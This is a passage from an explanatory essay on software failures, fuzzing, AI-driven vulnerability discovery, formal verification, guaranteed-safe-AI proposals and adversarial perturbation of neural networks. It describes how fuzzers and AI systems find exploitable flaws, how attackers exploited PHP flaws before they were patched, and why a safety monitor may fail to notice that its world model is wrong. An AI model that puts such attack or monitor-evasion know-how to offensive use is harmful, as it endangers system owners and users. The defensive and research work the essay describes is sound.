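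The Amazon Web Services outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two copies of a program interfered with each other, not with a new release. According to Amazon's summary, the program updated the address list for DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. One copy was unusually slow. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but the other copy then installed a more recent list, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. The other copy was meanwhile deleting outdated lists and removed that one, which left the database with no address. Customers' programs and many of Amazon's own services could no longer find it.

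Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the service for starting virtual machines did not fully recover until the following afternoon. It had lost track of its physical servers while the database was unreachable. When it tried to register them all again, the work took so long that registrations expired before it finished and had to be queued again. Amazon's engineers ended this loop by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines involved. The loop was a metastable failure of the kind Huang and colleagues had described three years earlier. A staged release could not have stopped the outage that day, because the fault was already present and lay dormant until an unlucky sequence of events activated it. Amazon's division of its cloud into separate regions limited the damage, although some services in other regions relied on the one in Virginia.

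Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, went down on 18 November 2025 after its engineers changed the permissions on a database. According to its postmortem, the change made a query return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used the query's results to build a file for recognising bots, which it updated and sent to its whole network every five minutes. The software that read the file had room for 200 entries and normally needed about 60. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit, and the program stopped instead of falling back on the previous file. Like most of the catastrophic failures in the study by Yuan and colleagues, the outage resulted from an error that the software detected but handled badly.

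Cloudflare was introducing the permission change one part of the database at a time, which made the cause of the outage harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part had answered the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Releasing the file in stages would have helped much more, but Cloudflare had treated the file as data and not as a change to its software. On 5 December another setting went to the whole network within seconds and broke about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes.

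Releasing security rules in stages delays them, and any delay leaves customers exposed to the new attacks the rules are meant to stop. The corrected Patriot software arrived a day late even without a staged release. A trial of a few hours also can't reveal a fault that takes 20 hours to matter, such as the one in the Patriot's clock, however many machines take part.

### Missing cases and second guesses

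Cloudflare rebuilds and distributes one file every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, but postmortems are written only when something goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study has the same gap, because it could not count the errors that software had caught and handled correctly. Their figure of 92 per cent is therefore the share of catastrophic failures that involved badly handled errors, and it does not estimate how likely a badly handled error is to cause such a failure. The 21 metastable failures found among more than 600 reports do not give a reliable rate either, since many reports lacked the detail needed to recognise such a failure.

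Near misses are the most useful cases missing from the record, because they would show which faults give warning. The Israeli recordings from the Patriot missile system are a rare example, and they exist because Israeli commanders used the recorders that the Americans had refused. Companies also choose which outages to describe in public, and paying customers put more pressure on the large cloud providers than on other companies to explain theirs.

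Hindsight makes the decisive mistake look more obvious than it was. The Ariane Board noted that reviews in a project of that size deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems", and the decision about converting the horizontal bias was one of many. Investigators who know how the flight ended can name the test that would have exposed the fault, but the engineers had to choose their tests without that knowledge.

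Investigators also have to decide where to stop asking why. For the Patriot, they could blame the rounding, the places where programmers forgot to use the new conversion, the assumption that crews would not run a battery for long, the vague message of 21 February, or the slow delivery of the repair. A change to any of these might have let the battery track the Scud, so counts of accidents by "root cause" partly reflect the habits of the people counting.

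## Machine search for failing inputs

Accident investigators can identify the test that would have exposed a fault only after the fault has caused damage. Security engineers try to find such tests before any damage occurs, and attackers look for the same tests.

### When someone chooses the input

Suppose a fault in a web server shows up on one request in 10¹⁵, and the server receives ten requests a second. Ordinary users would trigger the fault about once in three million years, far too rarely for the rule of three to be useful. An attacker who knows which request triggers it can send that request today, so the probability of failure under the attacker's operational profile is 1.

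Attackers also benefit from the predictability that Turing saw in discrete machines. They can run their own copy of a program, try inputs on it for months without anyone noticing, and expect whatever breaks their copy to break other people's. (Researchers attack neural networks in a similar way, with deliberately chosen inputs that they call adversarial examples.)

Security engineers call a fault a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to do something the system's owner has not allowed. An attacker can trigger it deliberately even if it rarely occurs in ordinary use, so defenders need to know how hard it is to find.

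### Rewarding partial progress

The most common automatic method is fuzzing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. Fuzzing needs only a crude oracle (a way to tell whether the program has failed), because no input should make a program crash.

Blind mutations of an input are very unlikely to reach some parts of a program, according to Google's *american fuzzy lop*, the guide to the widely used fuzzer AFL. AFL therefore tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. According to Google's *The afl-fuzz approach*, it starts with a queue of example files. It takes one, trims it as far as it can without changing the program's behaviour, makes many altered copies and runs the program on each. If a copy reaches a new part of the code, AFL adds it to the queue and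 later alters it in turn.

Suppose a program has a fault that it reaches only if a file starts with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all four at once can take up to 2³², or 4.3 billion, tries, which would take about 50 days at a thousand tries a second. But if the program checks one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, each correct byte takes it one branch further. A fuzzer can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that reaches new code, and move on to the second. It then needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, which take about a second.

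Real fuzzers also have to find the right place in the file. If the file is 100 bytes long and the fuzzer changes one random byte to a random value, it has one chance in 25,600 of making the next correct change. Four such changes require about 102,000 tries on average, which still takes less than two minutes.

This program rejects a file with three correct bytes just as it rejects one with none, so its output does not reveal partial progress. Its internal behaviour, however, changes with each additional correct byte, and the fuzzer uses those changes to find the correct bytes one at a time. Without such intermediate changes, the search stalls. Many programs compare all four bytes in a single instruction, so testers rebuild them to compare one byte at a time. A program may also require a file to contain a fingerprint of its own contents, such as an MD5 hash. Almost any change to the file then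 makes the fingerprint wrong, so testers usually switch that check off.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Testers can also search systematically if failures depend on only a few conditions at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a NASA scientific data system and counted how many parameter values had to coincide to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

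In the NASA system, 67 per cent of the failures needed only a single value to trigger them, and 98 per cent needed no more than three in combination. Earlier studies found similar patterns. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of values would have exposed 97 per cent of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four values to trigger it. In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six.

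This could greatly reduce testing. A device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations. If no failure needs more than four values, testers only have to cover every combination of values for any four settings. There are 4,845 ways to choose the four settings and 10,000 ways to set them, which makes 48,450,000 combinations. Each test covers 4,845 of these, so testers need at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. In a smaller example from LogiGear Magazine, 13 tests cover all three-way combinations of ten yes-or-no settings, which have 1,024 combinations in total.

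*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn worked, calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason!". The method works best when each setting has few values. Otherwise testers have to group the values into classes and assume that the program treats every value in a class alike. A tester who put all long lists into one class could easily miss the binary search bug.

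A failure that needs only one condition can still be hard to find. Kuhn and colleagues count the Ariane 5 accident as one, because a horizontal speed higher than Ariane 4's was enough to cause it. A tester would still have had to think of trying such a speed. The four-byte example also involves only one parameter, with one bad value in 4.3 billion. The method may also work less well for software that depends on the order of events, and order usually mattered in the failures Yuan and colleagues studied.

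The counts cover only failures that somebody understood. Of 342 medical recalls, 233 lacked the detail needed to count the conditions, and these may include the most complicated failures. Even so, Kuhn and colleagues found no sign that failures in finished products were harder to trigger than those in systems under development. This is some evidence against the view that most faults left in large software need rare combinations of conditions to trigger them, though users are more likely to report faults that are easy to trigger.

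### The price of the next fault

When a fuzzer stops finding faults, its owner can run it on more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020) estimated the benefit in *Fuzzing* by running two coverage-guided fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They found that each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. If two machines find one more vulnerability than a single machine, finding ten more than a single machine would take about 1,024 machines.

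Finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes far fewer extra machines than finding new ones. The researchers estimate that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in six hours. They calculated this by dividing their recorded times by 512, not by running 512 machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so finding a new vulnerability would take more machines than estimated.

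Their explanation starts with a simple model of random testing. If an input reveals flaw *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

*S*(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*].

Each term stays close to 0 until *n* approaches 1/*pᵢ*, and then rises to nearly 1 within a few doublings. If the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, a thousand inputs reveal about 10 flaws, a million about 20 and a billion about 30. The number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the number of flaws found because the probabilities are spread so widely. If all the remaining flaws were equally hard to find, a fairly modest increase in computing power would reveal most of them.

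Later work supports the pattern, at least for how much code a fuzzer reaches. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which code coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. There is less evidence on vulnerabilities, because Böhme and Falk could count them directly only in a set of 25 programs known to contain some. Coverage growth doesn't always slow smoothly. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on one library for three months, coverage growth unexpectedly sped up partway through, then settled into a new logarithmic trend.

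The law also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers about their results, Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the work needed to find it "by orders of magnitude". In the four-byte example, feedback shortens the search from 50 days to a minute or two.

### AI systems join the search

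Language models can make a hard fault easier to find because they can read the code and work out what an input must contain to trigger it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours, searching real open-source software for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

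Finding many of these flaws did not require AI. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs for up to six hours at a time, directing it to the parts that contained the planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The Java programs often needed inputs that followed the rules of a format such as XML, and random changes tend to break those rules. The AI systems did about equally well in both languages.

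The systems could themselves fail abruptly. Those that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final. Another produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw, then crashed because it ran out of resources.

The teams then turned to software in everyday use, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had given to about 50 partner organisations but not to the public. The model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as serious.

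Fixing them has been much slower. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the figures on Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Not every reported vulnerability has been confirmed. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without checking them first, because some maintainers had asked for them directly. The company also thinks it misses some patches. But it says there is a real shortage of people to write them, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked it to slow down.

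The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found it strange that so few of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. Companies have reasons to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders then can't check the totals. Firefox provides stronger evidence, because its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version while testing the model. The research group Epoch AI found a spike in the vulnerabilities published by 21 major organisations, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it.

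### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider take control of a server. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, had survived for years, according to a newsletter article of the same name (Popular AI, 2026).

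Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the defenders' lead was short. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and says mass activity began soon after the release. Word of the flaws had leaked early, so the attackers may not have found them independently.

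The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites as a precaution. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins is not enough to tell, because the precautions may have prevented others.

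After two flaws had been fixed, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another serious one, on the same day that SC Media UK reported on the decoy servers. This flaw did not get an emergency patch.

### Whether defenders can run out of faults

A program that never changes contains a finite number of faults, so in principle its owners could fix them all. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) approaches the question through the halting problem, but that result doesn't prevent owners from fixing every fault in a particular program. In practice, it is hard for them to know when they have finished. If a fuzzer finds nothing for a month, there may still be faults that are hard for that fuzzer to find, as most of the planted Java flaws were.

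Defenders can estimate how many vulnerabilities remain by comparing two independent searches. Suppose each finds 100 vulnerabilities, and 20 are the same. The second search found a fifth of the first search's vulnerabilities, so it may have found about a fifth of all of them, which would make the total about 500. But both searches tend to find the easy ones, for the same reason that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the true total is probably above 500. In one real case of overlap, the security company VulnCheck counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

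Most programs also keep changing, and new code brings new faults. So defenders can probably reduce the number of faults in software that is in active use, but not remove them all.

Fixing the bugs that fuzzing finds makes it harder for attackers to find more. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines for a month, a hundred times its usual number, and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. By their law, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. An attacker with a better tool might need far fewer, so defenders have to repeat the search whenever the tools improve.

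They gain this advantage only once users have installed the fixes. Until then, others can easily rediscover the flaws, and a published fix makes this easier because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Arghire reported that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when its fixes came out.

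## What proof has achieved and where gaps remain

Unlike a fuzzer, a proof can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would pick, as long as its assumptions hold.

### What a proof establishes

The corrected line from binary search, *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2, is short enough to prove by hand. The programmer begins with a precondition, which must be true before the line runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards:

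- Precondition: 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high* ≤ 2,147,483,647
- Postcondition: *low* ≤ *result* ≤ *high*

Computer scientists write such a claim as {*P*} *C* {*Q*} and call it a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare. It means that if *P* is true when the program *C* starts, *Q* is true when *C* finishes.

By the precondition, *high* − *low* lies between 0 and 2,147,483,647, so it fits in 32 bits. Halving it and dropping any remainder gives a number between 0 and *high* − *low*, so adding *low* gives a number between *low* and *high*, which also fits. This argument covers about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 73 years.

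The same attempt fails for the old line, (*low* + *high*) / 2, because the precondition doesn't keep the sum below the limit. The programmer can either repair the line or add to the precondition that the list has no more than 1,073,741,824 entries, which anyone using the function must then ensure.

Proofs about real programs have too many steps for people to check reliably. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are programs that check each step against the rules of logic. But a proof assistant would also have accepted Bentley's proof of the faulty line if he had specified that integers have no upper limit.

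The postcondition also doesn't guarantee a fast search. A function that always returned *low* would satisfy it, and binary search would still find its target, but only by going through the list one entry at a time. To rule that out, the programmer has to require the result to be the average of the two ends, rounded down.

### The seL4 kernel

The programs Parnas had seen proved correct by 1985 were all well under 500 lines and did neat mathematical tasks. He thought researchers were far from handling "even small software systems". He also distrusted long proofs that only their author reads, and knew of no way to prove a program correct when hardware fails in unknown ways.

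In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof of seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C, according to the team's research group, Trustworthy Systems. The proof itself is 200,000 lines long.

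The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, a detailed design, and the C code. They then proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the code does only what the design allows. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

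Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Proofs can also be as sensitive to small changes as programs are. One new feature changed less than 5 per cent of the code but broke properties that much of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Before verification of the C code began in earnest, ordinary use and porting the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the design or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

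According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The comparison is more convincing than the clean record alone, because both kinds of code belong to the same project and have been in use for the same years.

So Parnas's judgement about small systems no longer holds. He also complained that the formulas describing a program are often harder to understand than the program itself, whereas seL4's abstract specification is a third as long as its C code when both are written in the same notation. But the missile-defence software he was writing about would have needed at least ten million lines, according to an estimate that Smith cites. If effort grew only in proportion to length, proving that much code at seL4's rate would take more than 12,000 person-years,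 not counting work on the tools.

His point about hardware failures also applies to the seL4 proof, because the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and real chips sometimes don't. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists this and the other assumptions. The proof also relies on the correctness of the assembly code, the roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the management of the processor's cache. It assumes that no other device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof of confidentiality doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing.

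In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's machine code does what the C code requires. On processors where that proof is available, users no longer have to trust the compiler.

### A compiler with a proof

A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert, a C compiler developed in France, comes with a proof of its own. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), this proof guarantees that the assembly code behaves as the source code requires, provided that the compiler finishes its translation and the source program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined.

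Researchers at the University of Utah tested this in 2011 with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They translated each one with several compilers and looked for differences in the results, so they needed no other oracle. Over three years they reported 325 bugs in compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. (Unlike Knight and Leveson, they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.)

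CompCert also had bugs, six of them in an early stage of the compiler that the proof did not yet cover. Because of one of these, a compiled program evaluated −1 ≤ x as false when x could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs made CompCert write an offset of −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can't hold a value below −32,768. CompCert's description of the processor had left out that limit, but another tool caught the error.

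The Utah researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, although they found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to part of the early stage. About six processor-years of testing with Csmith found no case where the version then in development produced wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé found the same pattern in later bugs. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the final stage, where unverified code expands and prints the assembly instructions. They blame these bugs on tedious work and a lack of systematic testing. They also think researchers pay too much attention to exotic logical risks, such as bugs in the Coq proof assistant. On average, someone finds one critical bug a year in Coq, but a programmer is very unlikely to prove something false by accident because of one.

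A bug in an extended version of the CompCert compiler shows how a proof can succeed on a wrong description of a chip. On one processor, a special instruction returns 0 if it reads from an invalid address, and the compiler's developers copied this rule from the manual. But their model treated an address just past the end of a block of data as invalid, whereas the chip checks only whole pages of memory. The real chip could therefore return whatever was stored at that address. Until the developers corrected the model, the proofs succeeded and could have justified an optimisation that gave wrong results.

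Engineers now use CompCert in safety systems for nuclear power plants. At the company Framatome, they draw a reactor's protection logic as a diagram, and a program turns the diagram into C (Berard and Kreckel, 2026, *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*). A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks the C against the diagram before CompCert translates it. Berard and Kreckel noticed that CompCert was slow at copying blocks of data, a job it leaves to unproved code. In a research version, they wrote a faster method and proved most of it correct, which leaves less unproved code for users to trust.

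### Bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during more than eight months of searching IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research prototypes keep copies of data on several servers, and all three have machine-checked proofs. None of the bugs was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, where even mature systems without proofs have many bugs.

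Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, this layer treated each network read as a complete request, so the server could crash when only part of a request had arrived.

Chapar's layer assumed a reliable network, but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Suppose Alice stores "NA" under a heading and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads the request and stores "Reply" under another heading. If the network delivers Alice's first message again, the server applies it again. A third user then sees Bob's reply but finds "NA" where the request should be, which is the kind of inconsistency the proof was meant to exclude.

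Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require that a request take effect only once if the network duplicated it.

Fonseca and colleagues point out that the faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testers know where to look. Their testing kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They concede that they focused on the systems' own source code and may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

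### Whether a proof can reach the world

Smith had predicted this kind of gap in 1985, when he argued that a proof relates a program only to a model. He wrote that no theory relates the model to the world, and that simulations don't help because programmers build them from the same model.

He also doubted that anyone could write down everything they wanted. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator only by its temperature, volume and price has not required it to be structurally sound or safe to open. People fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of his day lacked.

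In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued more generally in *Communications of the ACM* that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but no proof can guarantee what a program will do on a computer, because running it is a physical process. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote a joint letter saying the journal should not have published the article. Critics objected that Fetzer was attacking a claim people in the field did not make. Verifiers prove things about a model of the machine, much as engineers calculate the load on a model of a bridge, and both know that the model may be wrong.

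There is little dispute that proof has limits. seL4's developers write that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The practical value of proof depends on how many failures come from code that departs from its specification, which proof can prevent, rather than from a wrong specification or model.

How much a proof would have helped varies from system to system. Most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied came from badly written error handling, and a proof against a specification that covered those errors would have exposed many of them. It would have done little to prevent the loss of the Mars Polar Lander or the false alarm at the Thule warning station, whose designers had not accounted for the moon.

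Dijkstra thought the specification could keep the two kinds of problem apart. Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes him calling it a "logical 'firewall'" between them. He thought it took psychology and experiment to solve the "pleasantness problem", whether a machine that meets the specification is the one people want. Designing such a machine was the "correctness problem", which he thought required only the manipulation of symbols.

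Jackson replies that no such separation is possible when software acts on the world. Someone who writes software for a radiotherapy machine is really producing the treatment, so the software should be judged by whether patients receive the prescribed dose in the right place. The parts of the software also affect one another through things outside the computer, as when one part moves the machine's arm and another measures its position.

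He even denies that the firewall works for a program that prints the first thousand prime numbers, because the programmer has to know what a prime is. This objection is weak, since Dijkstra never suggested that programmers could do without mathematics.

The firewall has worked fairly well but not perfectly for seL4. While proving the C code correct, the team had to add 34 restrictions to the specifications, such as the largest identifier the kernel can handle, because users needed to know about them.

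Jackson's example of a pendulum clock suggests why a kernel is an easier case. Early clocks ran fast in winter and slow in summer. Clockmakers could not tell customers to use them in only one season, so they invented a pendulum that compensated for temperature. The developers of seL4 can tell customers not to attach a device that overwrites the kernel's memory, because those customers are engineers who can comply. The designers at Thule could not exclude the moon from their system's environment in this way.

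### AI-written proofs

The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months to write, and the proof took sixty times as long. AI systems can now do much of the work of writing such proofs.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models trained on existing seL4 proofs. At each point in a proof, the model suggests a next step and Isabelle tries it. Other tools repair faulty steps and look for counterexamples that let the search abandon hopeless directions early. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because Isabelle checks every step.

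The best version of the AI proved 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems in the test, whereas an earlier system proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. When experts worked with the AI, their share of the proof-writing fell by an average of 79.8 per cent.

AI systems also write the programs themselves. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the Lean language without human help. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved it correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data is no larger than a limit the user sets. (A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the tests still matter.)

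kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack on this code. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation, so as not to reveal that the program was verified, and gave it to a Claude agent with several fuzzers. In more than 105 million runs they found no memory errors in the verified code.

They did find two bugs outside it. The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs, and it ran out of memory and crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requests *n* bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number possible, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program may then write far more data than the space can hold. This is the same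 kind of mistake as the one in binary search, and a binary search proved correct in Lean would still depend on this runtime.

In its *lf-lean* project, the company Theorem Labs used AI to translate code from Rocq to Lean and prove the translations faithful. This was 350 times as fast as doing the work by hand. People defined what counted as a faithful translation once, and did not have to review each result.

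In all these cases somebody already had a specification or could easily write one. The seL4 theorems existed, the main property of a compression program fits on one line, and a translation only has to match the original. The usual benchmarks for verified code also give the AI a specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) notes that verified code is still rare in production because it is expensive.

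Whether writing specifications is now the bottleneck depends on how far these savings carry over to new software. If AI cut the work on seL4's proof by 80 per cent, the proof would still take 48 person-months, twelve times as long as the specification took. If AI made the proof 350 times as fast, it would take less than one person-month, and writing the specification would be the larger job.

If proofs took less work, specifications would improve too. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification, many of them to fix design faults. But a failed proof can only reveal conflicts between things people have written down.

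### Proving an AI system safe

The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposed using proof to make AI systems safe. The scheme needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within the model. For example, before an AI system could change the settings of a power grid, the verifier would have to prove that the change was very unlikely to cause a blackout.

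Critics have mostly attacked the world model. Andrew Dickson argued later that year that nobody has models of the physical world detailed enough for strong proofs about the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases. This is essentially Smith's objection. To see how much it matters, suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about 1 per cent, and a better proof would not reduce it.

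Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, and a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup system when events contradict the model. The monitor helps only if it detects the contradiction before harm occurs. At Thule, the radar received strong echoes, as the designers' model predicted for a missile attack, so the echoes would not have triggered such a monitor.

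The British research agency ARIA took up the idea in a £59 million programme under Dalrymple. The AI-written proofs of 2026 make the verifier more plausible than when the paper appeared, at least for software. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, supervised Yao's thesis on that kind of proof. But proofs about software use the rules of a programming language in place of a world model, and people wrote those rules. None of the 2026 results described here needed a model of a power grid or a human body. Researchers can also prove some things about neural networks directly, mostly that a small enough change to a given input won't change the network's answer.

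## Small changes to neural networks and their inputs

Such proofs are possible because a neural network, unlike most programs, is usually a continuous function. A network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The output of each step changes without jumps as the inputs or weights change. But the function can still be very steep, so even a change too small to notice may change the network's output a lot.

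### How steep a network can be

If one layer has Lipschitz constant *K*₁ and the next has *K*₂, the two together have a constant of at most *K*₁*K*₂. If each layer in a 20-layer network can at most double a difference between inputs, the bound for the whole network is 2²⁰, about a million. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses this product as an upper bound and gets a lower bound from the network's slopes at real data points.

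The product of the layers' constants can be far too high. Suppose the first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

A neural network can be sensitive to small changes in its input even before it is trained. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produced it. According to *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), this constant grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs in a ReLU network with random weights.

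Some networks have no Lipschitz constant. Language models combine information from different words in a step called attention, which multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. Like *x*², this step gets steeper as the numbers get larger. *LipsFormer* (2023) describes modern networks as rarely Lipschitz continuous, because one such component is enough to make the whole network non-Lipschitz. Engineers can design networks to avoid this. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) derives a Lipschitz bound for an entire language model from limits on its parts.

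A neural network's last step is usually a choice between discrete options. An image classifier gives each label a score and chooses the highest. If "cat" scores 5.00 and "dog" 4.99, raising the score for "dog" by just over 0.01 changes the answer. A language model also uses scores to choose its next token, so rounding differences can lead to different responses to identical requests. Its input is also discrete, since there is no text halfway between "can" and "can't".

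### Many small changes at once

The simplest network has a single score,

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Raising the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε increases every term, and the score rises by

ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, three for each pixel. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, though nobody could see the change in the image.

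If the attacker instead chose the direction of each input's change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.015 here. The chosen change has √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of the random one, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs. A tester who adds random noise to images may therefore find that the classifier's output barely changes, even though an attacker can fool it at will.

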